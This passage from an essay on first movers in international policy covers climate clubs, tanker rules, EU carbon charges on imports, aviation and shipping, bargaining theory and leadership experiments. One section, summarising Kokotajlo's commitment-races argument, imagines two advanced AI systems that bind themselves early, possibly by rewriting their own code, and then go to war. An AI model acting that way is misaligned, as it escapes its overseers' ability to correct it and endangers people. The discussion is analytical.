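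Small clubs have much less leverage. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) adapts Nordhaus's model and finds that if the United States and the European Union form an ordinary club and no other country joins, global emission cuts rise only from 7 to 9 per cent of the efficient level. He proposes making it easier to join by having the two leaders threaten tariffs only against countries whose carbon price falls below a set fraction of their own. With that fraction at 43 per cent, which he judges low enough to avoid a trade war, cuts reach 32 per cent of the efficient level. The leaders also raise their own carbon price, because each increase now leads other countries to raise theirs.

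Iverson also considers a case where one of the leaders is "too big to punish", so its partner cannot hold it to the agreement. Cuts then fall to 16 per cent of the efficient level. The strength of an external penalty depends on how much the first mover matters to the rival, and a rival of equal size may care very little about the penalty.

Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, question whether penalties are necessary, objecting that Nordhaus reasons from one of the simplest models of treaty-making. In their model, countries can abandon an agreement and negotiate again. Members of a large, effective agreement may stay because the next round could produce a small, useless one. They must be optimistic enough to keep negotiating after a failure, but not so optimistic that they leave a successful agreement hoping to free-ride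 on the next. Such an agreement can hold without tariffs, although it may come only after a series of failed ones.

### Double-hulled tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled part of its crude oil cargo. The United States Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which covered foreign as well as American ships. The Act required new tankers calling at American ports to have a double hull, which leaves a space between the oil and the sea, and set dates by which older single-hulled ships had to stop calling. In March 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, amended its pollution convention to require double hulls, or an approved equivalent, on large tankers ordered from July 1993 onwards.

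The Act prevented free-riding by denying access to a market. An owner who ordered a new single-hull ship could not pay a fee and carry oil to Texas anyway. Nor could the owner comply only on routes where the law applied, because a ship's hull cannot be changed between voyages. Tankers last for decades and move between routes as freight rates change, so an owner had reason to build to the American standard even for a ship that might rarely visit American ports. Once some owners had paid for double hulls, they stood to gain from a rule that made their competitors pay for them too.

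The closure was incomplete. Until 2015 the Act let single-hulled tankers unload at a deepwater port off Louisiana or transfer their oil to other vessels in designated areas far from the coast. Owners could also keep existing ships on routes that avoided the United States.

Gruber's first inequality seems to hold here. Congress wanted double hulls to protect American shores, and it had reason to keep the rule whatever other countries did. Governments that disliked the rule could accept a divided tanker market or help write an international standard. They chose the standard and won a concession. The 1992 amendment also allowed a design that American law did not accept, with a horizontal deck across the middle of the tanks.

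The sequence does not prove that the Act caused the amendment, because the spill had alarmed other governments too. But a similar sequence followed a decade later, after the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* sank off France and Spain in 1999 and 2002. The European Union adopted its own faster timetable for banning single-hulled tankers from its ports, and the International Maritime Organization agreed to a similar acceleration in December 2003. Both times, an accident and a major importer's law preceded the international rule. The accidents can explain why governments acted, but they explain less well why governments chose rules so close to those an importer had just adopted. Pressure from that importer is the most likely reason.

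### The European carbon border charge

Heavy industry in the European Union has to buy permits for its carbon emissions. Since 1 January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity into the Union have owed a comparable charge for the emissions from producing those goods. Swissinfo's *How Europe's carbon border tax will change trade and climate policy* (2026) explains that the Union charges only the difference if the exporting country already prices carbon. By pricing carbon itself, a foreign government can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the Union.

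This incentive is stronger when the country sells more of its steel to Europe. Suppose its steelworks emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 10 million of them from making steel for Europe, and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne. The border charge comes to €800 million. A domestic price of €80 would keep that money at home, but the steelworks would also have to pay for the other 90 million tonnes. If 60 million tonnes came from making steel for Europe, the domestic price would be far more attractive. Unlike a tanker owner, a steelmaker can comply in part by sending Europe steel from its cleanest plants and selling the rest elsewhere.

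Nordhaus doubted in 2015 that such charges would bring many countries in, because they reach only the carbon in traded goods. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, for instance, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. The European charge does indeed cost trading partners little. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, put the cost at no more than 1.2 per cent of any country's exports to the Union, although it could be sizeable for iron, steel and aluminium.

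Even so, there is evidence that governments have responded. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and compares those that sell more of the affected goods to Europe with those that sell less. Since the European Commission previewed the charge in 2019, the more exposed countries have announced significantly more carbon-pricing policies. On average, each additional percentage point of exposure raises the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2 per cent.

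Those data end before any importer owed the charge, so governments were reacting to the prospect of it, as one would expect if they believed the Union would impose it. The comparison also accounts for worldwide trends, such as growing concern about the climate, because these would affect exposed and unexposed countries alike. It is less able to rule out influences that mainly affect Europe's close trading partners. Turkey and several Balkan states, for example, sell a lot to the Union and also hope to join it, so they have another reason to copy its laws. Announcing a carbon price is also easier than putting an effective one in place, and a government could set a price too low to change how its steelworks operate.

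Individual cases show the same difficulty. Turkey launched an emissions-trading scheme it had been preparing for years, China extended its own, and Japan cited the European charge when it advanced its climate policies. Modern Ghana's *EU carbon border tax redraws rules for trade in carbon-heavy goods* reports these moves and cites trade specialist Marios Tokas, who cautions that the charge was not the only influence on them. The charge may have hastened decisions that governments were already inclined to make.

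*The potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to foster climate cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2026) uses a trade model in which each country chooses whether to price carbon. In the model, the EU's carbon charge on imports makes pricing worthwhile for four countries, which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research names as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*. The model calculates where those countries' interests lie, but it does not show that the charge changed what they did. South Korea, for example, has run an emissions-trading scheme since 2015, well before the EU proposed the charge.

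The same study, as reported in Down To Earth's *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders*, estimates that a European carbon price of $100 a tonne cuts emissions within the Union by 505 million tonnes a year, but the net global cut is only 305 million because production moves abroad. The border charge raises the global cut to 399 million even if no other country changes its policy, and to 691 million if the four partners adopt carbon prices. China, however, would find joining worthwhile only at a carbon price below $20. A Union already determined to price carbon thus has good reason to levy the charge with or without followers, which makes its commitment easier to believe.

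The response has also been uneven. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* finds the effect mainly among high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) calls the charge a unilateral version of a climate club, and adds that lower-income countries have barely responded, probably because they lack the money and the administrators to run a carbon market. Joining may cost such a country more than the charge, so it keeps exporting and pays, or sells less to Europe.

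On 1 December 2026, European governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to expand and strengthen the EU's carbon border charge, Reuters reported in *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Wider coverage would subject more of each partner's exports to the charge, making a domestic carbon price more attractive. It would also give governments that reject the approach more reason to complain. India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the charge as a unilateral measure, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

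## Rivals who withdraw, resist or commit first

Importers of Indian and South African steel still owe the European charge, even though the Indian and South African governments condemn it. Other governments have gone further by forbidding their companies to comply with a first mover's policy, threatening the first mover's exporters, or promising before the policy took effect that they would refuse to comply.

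### Three kinds of withdrawal

A rival under pressure may leave the joint arrangement but continue the activity. Airline B does this if it stops exchanging baggage with A but keeps flying its own unscreened bags. That protects A, but a country that leaves a climate club and keeps emitting still affects the remaining members, because greenhouse gases mix in one atmosphere. Those members lose both the departing country's emission cuts and its tariff.

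A rival may instead stop the activity altogether. If B stops flying, its unscreened bags disappear, but its passengers will probably book with another airline. Leakage is economists' term for the shift of an activity to places or firms that a restriction does not cover. Beaufils and colleagues estimate that leakage offsets about 40 per cent of the domestic emission cut from a European carbon price with no border charge.

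Leakage usually makes a policy less effective without making it harmful, but it can increase total damage when production moves to a more harmful producer. If a producer that causes 1 unit of damage per item stops making 100 items, and a producer that causes 2 units per item makes 60 of them instead, total damage rises from 100 to 120. The policy backfires when the share of production that moves, multiplied by the ratio of the new producer's damage per item to the original producer's, exceeds 1. Driving out a careful rival can therefore be worse than doing nothing, while driving out the most careless one reduces damage as long as total output does not grow.

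The first mover may also withdraw its own commitment. This is the right choice if nobody will follow and its effort achieves little alone. But withdrawing harms the shared aim if rivals had begun to follow, or if they learn that the first mover gives in to pressure. A first mover that has to withdraw can limit the harm by getting something in return, such as talks on a common rule.

### Retaliation

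A rival that retaliates tries to make the commitment do the first mover more harm than good. Each side then has to guess how much harm the other will tolerate. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models this problem for a state that demands part of something another state owns and threatens war if the owner refuses.

Suppose the disputed thing is worth 1, and the coercer would win a war half the time but lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. A tough target would also lose 0.1 by fighting, so it will give up as much as 0.6 to avoid war. A weak target would lose 0.3, so it will give up as much as 0.8. If the coercer doesn't know which it faces, it can safely demand 0.6. Demanding 0.8 gets more from a weak target but leads to war with a tough one, and war is worth only 0.4 to the coercer. The larger demand is worth the risk if the chance that the target is tough is below one half.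 If the coercer would lose 0.3 by fighting, that chance would have to be below one third.

Powerful coercers may meet refusal more often because they can risk asking for more. Sechser adds that threats by states with a nuclear advantage have tended to fail more often.

Targets also refuse demands they would otherwise accept if they expect more to follow. A weak target that accepts a demand of 0.8 reveals its weakness, so the coercer will demand as much next time. If a future dispute is worth half as much as the present one, the largest demand a weak target will accept now falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A coercer can therefore gain by making a believable promise not to make further demands. Sechser leaves open whether his results apply to economic pressure, but a government facing a foreign carbon charge has a similar reason to refuse at the start, because the foreign authority can later raise or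 extend the charge.

Refusers can also protect one another by acting together. Barrett's trade bans were believable only against the last few outsiders. When twenty large countries refuse together, the first mover can punish them only by giving up much of its own trade.

### When both sides can bind themselves

A rival can also commit to refusing before it comes under pressure. Suppose each airline in the earlier game of chicken can sign a binding contract not to pay for the shared scanner, without knowing whether the other has signed. If neither signs, they split the bill.

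| Each airline's cost | B binds itself | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 280, 280 | 0, 150 |
| **A stays free** | 150, 0 | 75, 75 |

An airline does better to bind itself if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is below about 37 per cent. If both think this, both sign, and each loses 280 when it could have paid 75.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the ability to make such commitments can push both sides to make them too soon. The argument is about consequentialists, which Kokotajlo defines as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who might give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

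What matters is the order in which the agents learn about each other. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each wants to commit before learning much about the other. Both would do better if they first took time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish bullying. They use slightly different formulas for a fair share, so when they meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying and they go to war.

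People are poorly equipped for such races. Kokotajlo mentions a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she could not bind herself to carry it out, but an AI system might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code. People also seem to use commitment cautiously when it is available to them. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let subjects bind themselves in advance to reject low offers, and the subjects exploited this power less than theory predicts.

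One reply to Kokotajlo is that an agent should commit to a fair split and reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If a rival demands $6 out of $10, an agent that considers $5 fair accepts slightly less often than five times in six, so the rival gets a little under $5 on average. DiGiovanni objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this policy deters only rivals who adjust their demands to it. A rival that has already committed to demanding $6, expecting the other agent to give in, will do so anyway, and about one time in six both will get nothing.

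DiGiovanni also considers a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for avoiding a fight when demands clash. Each side makes a series of counteroffers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too, until the two series meet. Neither side can gain by starting with a greedier demand. But a side that expects the other to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because it fears the other would demand more once there was no danger of a fight.

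In *Safe Pareto Improvements*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) propose that each side keep its original demand but agree to renegotiate if the demands clash. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to do this and is guaranteed at least its worst payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing. They also prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. In the scanner game, the guarantee would limit an airline's loss to 150, the price of the whole scanner. Clashes would be cheaper, but the airlines would still have a reason to race to commit, because an airline that binds itself alone still pays nothing.

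### Foreign flights in the European carbon market

In 2008 the European Union passed a law to bring aviation into its carbon market from January 2012. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* explains that the law covered all international flights to and from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Airlines needed permits for the whole journey, so a flight from Beijing to Frankfurt required permits for fuel burned over Siberia. Airlines received most of the permits free, which kept the cost per passenger low. The law also allowed exemptions for flights arriving from countries that adopted equivalent measures.

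American airlines challenged the law, but the Union's highest court upheld it in December 2011. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part, or from raising fares to cover the cost, without government approval. Airbus complained that China was also holding up orders for its aircraft. Later that month, more than twenty governments, including China, the United States, India and Russia, met in Moscow and published a list of possible countermeasures, such as new charges on European airlines. The United States Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply.

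After China's ban, its airlines could no longer give way, like Schelling's agent whose board has limited what he may pay. It was up to Europe to avoid a conflict. The EU could fine the airlines and eventually shut them out of its airports, but China could do the same to European airlines and buy its aircraft from Boeing.

In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by applying the scheme only to flights within the European Economic Area. It said this would support negotiations at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. President Obama still signed the American law two weeks later.

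In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, known as CORSIA. Airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset whatever they emit above a baseline, now 85 per cent of the 2019 level, but the scheme does not limit how much they emit. Countries could choose whether to take part before 2027, and China did not volunteer.

The Union kept its exemption for long-haul flights temporary. Its carbon market was to expand to all flights leaving the EEA from January 2027 if CORSIA fell short of the goals of the Paris climate agreement or covered less than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. Euronews (2026) cited an industry estimate that CORSIA covered about 60 per cent. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, expected coverage to rise to about 85 per cent.

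According to GreenAir News, the Commission concluded in July 2026 that CORSIA had failed but did not propose the expansion that the law prescribed. Its proposal, described in Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), leaves the scope unchanged until the end of 2028 and adds some flights to nearby countries from 2029 to 2032. S&P Global reports that the addition covers flights from the EEA to places within 5,000 kilometres of the Union's geographic centre, along with all business jets. AeroXplorer's *EU ETS Aviation Could Expand in 2029* puts the addition at about 19 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, on top of the 64 million already covered.

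The 5,000-kilometre circle includes Istanbul and Dubai, whose airlines compete with European ones for connecting passengers, but not New York or Beijing. The United States and China, which resisted most effectively in 2012, would therefore keep the exemption for all their airline routes. Even so, ICAO (2026) immediately objected that the plan would undermine the only global scheme. The industry alliance Destination 2050 had already warned that expansion would "likely provoke an even stronger international backlash than in 2012". The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member governments, and the existing exemption was due to expire at the end of 2026.

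The pressure failed in its original aim. Foreign airlines never paid for their long-haul emissions, and fourteen years later the Commission was no longer asking most of them to. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to work through ICAO on aviation emissions, but by 2012 ICAO had not agreed on a binding scheme. It did so four years after Europe suspended its own. Airlines wanted a single worldwide scheme because they feared a patchwork of regional charges, and the European law had made that fear realistic. Europe probably hastened an agreement but had little influence over how strict it was.

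The agreement has since weakened Europe's position. IATA wants CORSIA to replace the European charge even on flights between European countries. Europe's threat to act if CORSIA fails the test is also weaker. If a further review in 2032 finds CORSIA satisfactory, the carbon market could shrink back to flights within the EEA, but SASHA Coalition's *EU ETS proposal* points out that the text prescribes no specific response if CORSIA fails again.

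### The vote on a shipping charge

In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted 63 to 16 for a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a gradually tightening standard for ship fuel and charge ships for emissions above the limit. Members were due to adopt it that October, but the United States committed itself beforehand to refusing it.

The day before the vote, President Trump wrote that the United States would not adhere to the carbon charge on shipping in "any way, shape, or form", according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, reports that the Trump administration had threatened the charge's supporters, especially developing countries, with tariffs and sanctions. Singapore proposed a one-year delay, Saudi Arabia called a vote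 on it, and the motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

The timing of the threats made it easier for governments to yield. A government that had supported the framework in April could vote for delay without saying it had changed its mind. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that many countries that had not declared a position voted for delay. It adds that a narrow majority for adoption might not have been enough, because the IMO prefers consensus and states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing.

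The more countries that must support a decision, the more a country can achieve by committing to refuse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a chosen amount. If a decision must be unanimous, wasteful conflict or delay is always possible. Under any majority rule, even one that requires a large majority, neither happens in equilibrium, because the others can reach agreement without a stubborn player. The IMO's rules lie between the two.

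In spring 2026 governments kept the framework as the basis for talks but agreed to consider alternatives, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026). The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme, and Saudi Arabia suggested letting shipowners invest directly in emission cuts. Talks in London ended in early December without a deal. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that negotiations will resume in April 2027 and no charge can now begin before 2029. Governments might still adopt a weaker version in October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

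The European Union's rules on shipping emissions remain in force, and Ship & Bunker expects that other regions will be more likely to adopt similar rules if the global talks stay blocked. The American threats have so far stopped the global rule, but they may leave shipowners paying several regional charges instead.

### What makes resistance more likely

Relative size matters because a rival can retaliate only if the first mover needs something from it. The owner of a single-hulled tanker could do little to hurt the United States, but China could withhold aircraft orders that mattered to Europe. A similar problem arises in Iverson's model of climate clubs when a member is "too big to punish". A large first mover may also provoke resistance by demanding more than a weaker one would, as Sechser's coercers do.

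A rival is more likely to retaliate if it has little to lose by doing so. China lost almost nothing by banning compliance, and its airlines could buy from another manufacturer. The aircraft orders also turned Airbus, a European company, against European policy, and it joined several airlines in urging their governments to back down. A country has even less to lose by threatening countries too weak to retaliate, which helps explain why the United States aimed its shipping threats at developing countries.

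Governments also resist more when they think the first mover has no right to act. America's hull law applied to ships entering its ports, and Europe's border charge applies to goods entering its market. But the aviation law charged for fuel that foreign airlines burned over other countries, and opponents called it a breach of sovereignty. The cost per passenger was small, so saving money was probably not their only motive. They may have objected to the principle or feared that accepting a small charge would lead to larger ones, and their behaviour is consistent with both.

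An international forum can give both sides a way to yield without admitting it. Through ICAO, Europe suspended its charge in the name of a global agreement, and China and the United States negotiated without obeying a European law. After the 2025 vote at the IMO, the Secretary-General told delegates that there were "no winners and losers" (Mishra, 2025, *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved*). But refusers can also use a forum to delay, and a first mover gains less from it when they lose nothing by delaying. Airlines that opposed a stronger CORSIA at least risked a wider European charge in 2027. The main risk for governments blocking the shipping charge is that more regions will introduce their own.

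## Signals, examples and later bargaining

A first mover can influence its rivals even if it can't close a market to them or withhold anything from them. If it knows something they don't, a costly step can win followers by changing their minds about what the policy is worth. When the two sides expect to negotiate later, the same step also changes what each would get if the talks failed, which often weakens the first mover's bargaining position.

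### Leading by example

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asks how a leader without authority can get rational people to follow her when she has reason to mislead them. In his model, the leader belongs to a team and knows better than the others how productive their work will be. She gains whenever they work harder, whether or not the extra effort leaves them better off.

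Suppose three people share their output equally. Output is their total effort multiplied by a return of either 3 or 6, and only the leader knows which. Each person's payoff is their share of the output minus half the square of their own effort. Since a follower keeps a third of what their effort produces, they will put in 1 unit of effort if they think the return is 3 and 2 units if they think it is 6.

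If the return is 3 and everyone knows it, the leader does 1 unit and gets 2.5. If she could persuade the others that the return was 6, they would each do 2 units and she would get 4.5 while still doing 1 unit. She would announce a high return whether or not it was true, so the others have no reason to believe her.

They can learn more by watching her work. When the return is 3, a leader who did 3 units to fool the others would get 2.5, the same as she gets by being honest, so she has no reason to do more than 3. When the return is 6, doing 3 units brings her 9.5, while the most she can get if the others think the return is low is 6. So if a leader does slightly more than 3 units, the others can safely conclude that she has seen a high return, and they do 2 units each.

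The signal is believable because the same effort benefits an honest leader more than a dishonest one. Each unit of effort gives her back 2 if the return is high and only 1 if it is low. Expense alone would not make the signal believable. For example, a firm that shuts a loss-making factory and calls it a sacrifice for the environment tells its rivals very little, because it would have shut the factory anyway.

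Followers can even do better than if they had known the truth from the start. If everyone knew the return was 6, all three would do 2 units and get 10 each. When only the leader knows and has to prove it, she does 3 units and gets about 9.5, while each follower gets about 12. Her extra work makes up for some of the free-riding in any team that shares its output.

In this model, one person's effort never makes another's less valuable. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) note in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* that moving in turn will often lower contributions when one person's effort does reduce the value of another's. If rivals treat a first mover's effort as a substitute for their own, the first mover therefore has to raise their estimate of the policy's value enough to outweigh their wish to cut back.

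### Followers in the laboratory

Potters and colleagues tested whether people follow a leader because of what she knows or because they want to return a favour. They paired 192 students at the University of Nottingham as leaders and followers, and changed the pairs over 18 rounds. In each round, each student could take 40 pence or make a contribution that paid both students 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. The leader always knew the amount. In some sessions the follower knew it too, and in some he saw the leader's choice before making his own.

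At 30 pence, the pair do best if both contribute, but each would rather keep the 40 pence. A follower who knows only the odds expects a contribution to bring him 30 pence, so he keeps his money. But if he sees an informed leader contribute, he can infer that the amount is 30 or 60 pence, an average of 45, so he should contribute too. A leader who foresees this should contribute at 30 pence, because she will get 60 pence if he copies her.

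| Share who contributed when the amount was 30 pence | Leader, choice hidden | Leader, choice visible | Follower, leader's choice hidden | Follower, leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the leader knew the amount** | 15% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| **Both knew the amount** | 16% | 27% | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the amount, followers copied 81 per cent of her contributions and 92 per cent of her refusals. Over all rounds, making her choice visible raised total contributions by about half. Average earnings rose from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and rose more for followers, from £10.40 to £12.30.

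When both players knew the amount, letting the leader set an example did not raise total contributions or earnings. When the amount was 30 pence, followers copied only a third of the leader's contributions. Contributing alone costs her 10 pence and a follower who joins her brings her 30, so she just breaks even if a third of her contributions are copied. Followers never contributed when she had not.

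The successful leaders' contributions were somewhat misleading, because they contributed when the amount was 30 pence as well as when it was 60. At 30 pence, a follower who copied his leader got 60 pence when he could have had 70 by keeping his money, but he couldn't tell which amount applied. Followers learned the true amount after each round and still went on copying. This was sensible, because after a leader contributed, copying earned them 91 pence on average, against 86 for holding back.

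Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, also tested Hermalin's idea, but found that leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. Potters and colleagues suggest that this was because Meidinger and Villeval used a more complicated game with several equilibria and let the same people play together repeatedly. That explanation seems right to me, but it also means that signalling has worked best in a very simple setting.

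*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which efforts are substitutes and both partners know all the payoffs. Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton gave each student 17 tokens to keep or put into an account that benefited both partners, with each token in the account adding less than the one before. One partner, here called the keen one, valued the account more than the other. In theory, a keen partner who moves first should give nothing, leave the other to give 6 tokens, and earn 1,340 points. In the experiment, keen partners averaged 1,203 points when they moved first and 1,289 when both partners chose at once. Second movers often punished a first mover who gave little or nothing by giving less than would have maximized their own earnings.

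Generous first movers received much less help. In another version, the keen partner valued the account so much more that it should have given 15 tokens whether it moved first or second. Keen partners averaged 1,321 points when they moved second but only 1,164 when they moved first, because the others mostly left the contributing to them. The students were more willing to punish a selfish first move than to reward a generous one, which is discouraging for a first mover that plans to do more than its share.

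Most experiments on leading by example use a simpler game, a prisoner's dilemma in which several players each choose how much to give. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled the individual decisions from 14 such studies, ten of them run in Germany. Each study picked some leaders at random and kept the same groups throughout. Players gave 37.9 per cent of their money in groups without a leader and 50.7 per cent in groups with one, where leaders gave 59.6 per cent and followers 47.8 per cent. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, finds a similar ratio, with followers giving about 79 per cent of what the leader gives.

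These averages can give a rough estimate of what a leader loses. In an example group of four, each member has 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each member.

| | Tokens given | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Member of a group without a leader** | 7.6 | 24.5 |
| **Leader** | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| **Follower** | 9.6 | 26.7 |

The leader earns about as much as she would in a leaderless group, while her followers get nearly all the gain. Eichenseer reports the same pattern and finds that few people are willing to lead. He also finds that leading works better when players can reward or punish one another, and worse when the leader changes often.

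The pooled studies look more encouraging than the sessions in which both students knew the amount. One likely reason is that their groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds, so a follower who matched the leader could hope to encourage her to keep giving. In the Nottingham sessions, partners changed constantly. Governments and large firms meet the same rivals for years, which makes the more encouraging result more likely, but their efforts also substitute for one another, a condition the pooled studies leave out.

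### Signals between governments

A government's early step can reveal several things, some of which lead other governments to do less. Brandt shows that if a country's costs are unrelated to those of other countries, it wants the others to believe its costs are high, because they will then expect little from it and cut more themselves. It can prove this only by cutting less than a low-cost country would be willing to. But an early cut can lead others to cut too if it reveals that costs are low everywhere.

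Even then, the first mover is likely to be disappointed. Brandt compares it to the winner of an auction, who tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Suppose the others' true response would be 5, and five governments make independent estimates spread evenly between 0 and 10. The highest estimate will average about 8.3. The government that made it is the most likely to act, and it will usually get less than it expected, even though the average estimate was correct.

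A government may instead want to show how badly it suffers from the pollution. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, model countries that will negotiate later and do not know how much the pollution harms one another. A country that would suffer greatly cuts its emissions early, by more than a country that would suffer little is willing to cut. The others conclude that the problem is serious and accept larger cuts in the agreement, so total emissions fall.

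This depends on how the later talks work. Brandt and Nannerup assume that when one country appears to suffer more from pollution, the agreement requires larger cuts from every country, including that one. They study only the case in which that country gains more from the others' cuts than it loses from its own. A tough negotiator might instead conclude from the same signal that a country so badly hurt will give up a lot to get an agreement.

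### A weaker position at the table

In his 1991 work on unilateral emission cuts, Michael Hoel also examined what happens when a country makes such a cut before negotiating. A negotiator's strength depends largely on its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. A country that has promised to cut anyway worsens its own fallback, because it will bear the cost alone, and improves its rival's, because the rival will get cleaner air without paying for it.

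The earlier worked example, in which two actors' efforts add up, can show the size of the effect. Suppose the actors cannot pay each other and settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which favours the side with less to lose if they fail to agree.

| What A will do if talks fail | Fallback for A, B | Effort agreed for A, B | Payoff for A, B |
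|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (no commitment)** | 28, 28 | 2.4, 2.4 | 28.8, 28.8 |
| **2.4 (commits to more)** | 27, 29.5 | 2.66, 2.15 | 27.5, 29.9 |
| **1.2 (commits to less)** | 28.8, 24.5 | 2.03, 2.79 | 30.5, 26.8 |

If A commits to 2.4 before the talks, it has to accept an agreement that gives it 27.5, less than the 28 it would have had if nobody had committed or negotiated. Total effort barely changes, because B's reduction nearly offsets A's increase.

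Early commitment can also lower the total. Suppose A can do no more than 2.4. Once it has committed to that much, it has nothing left to offer B, which already benefits from the most A can do. The talks fail and the total stays at 4.2, whereas an agreement without early commitment would have raised it to 4.8. According to Brandt, Hoel also found that a unilateral cut can raise total emissions, and he doubted that environmental groups were wise to press their governments for such cuts.

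The last row of the table shows the opposite temptation, where A gains by making sure it will do little if the talks fail. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2011), Beccherle and Tirole argue that countries expecting a later negotiation will do this. They may put off investing in clean technology, for instance, because a country that would find it costly to cut emissions can credibly say it will keep polluting without a deal. Postponing a binding agreement therefore does more damage than ordinary free-riding would during the delay.

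An early cut can also make talks more likely to fail when neither side knows the other's costs, as Konrad and Thum argue in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (2014). Suppose A wants B to close a dirty power station. Closing it would cost B anything from 0 to 10, with every figure equally likely, and only B knows the true cost. If A values the closure at 8 and can make one offer, its best offer is 4, which has a 40 per cent chance of being accepted. Now suppose A has already cleaned up its own power stations. The remaining pollution does less additional harm, so the closure is worth only 6 to A. A will then offer 3, and the chance of a deal falls to 30 per cent.

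All these arguments assume that an agreement is still possible. If talks have already failed and nobody expects another round, A has no bargaining position to protect, and its commitment to 2.4 raises the total from 4 to 4.2, as before. A group of countries might then achieve more by choosing cuts that give outsiders their own reasons to follow, such as by bringing down the price of clean equipment. A government deciding whether to go first therefore needs to judge how likely a good agreement is without its sacrifice, because an early cut may weaken an agreement that is close.

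### The Soviet test moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had said the pause would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times even though the United States kept testing. After more than twenty American tests, the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

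At first the Soviet pause in testing was a weak signal of interest in a permanent ban. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so even a government with no such interest could have paused without giving up much. Each extension strengthened the signal, because Soviet weapons designers fell further behind schedule while the Americans kept testing.

Even a perfectly believable signal might not have changed President Reagan's policy. His administration held that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and it wanted to test new designs. It also doubted that it could detect Soviet cheating. Learning that Gorbachev sincerely wanted a ban might have partly answered the last concern, but not the others. The pause had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for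 all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained, but it dropped the measure that October, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

A related Soviet step was more informative. In July 1986 the Soviet authorities let American scientists from a private group set up earthquake sensors near the main test site in Kazakhstan. This would have hurt a government that planned to test in secret much more than one that did not, and Hermalin's signal requires that difference. Two years later, the Soviet and American governments jointly measured explosions at each other's test sites.

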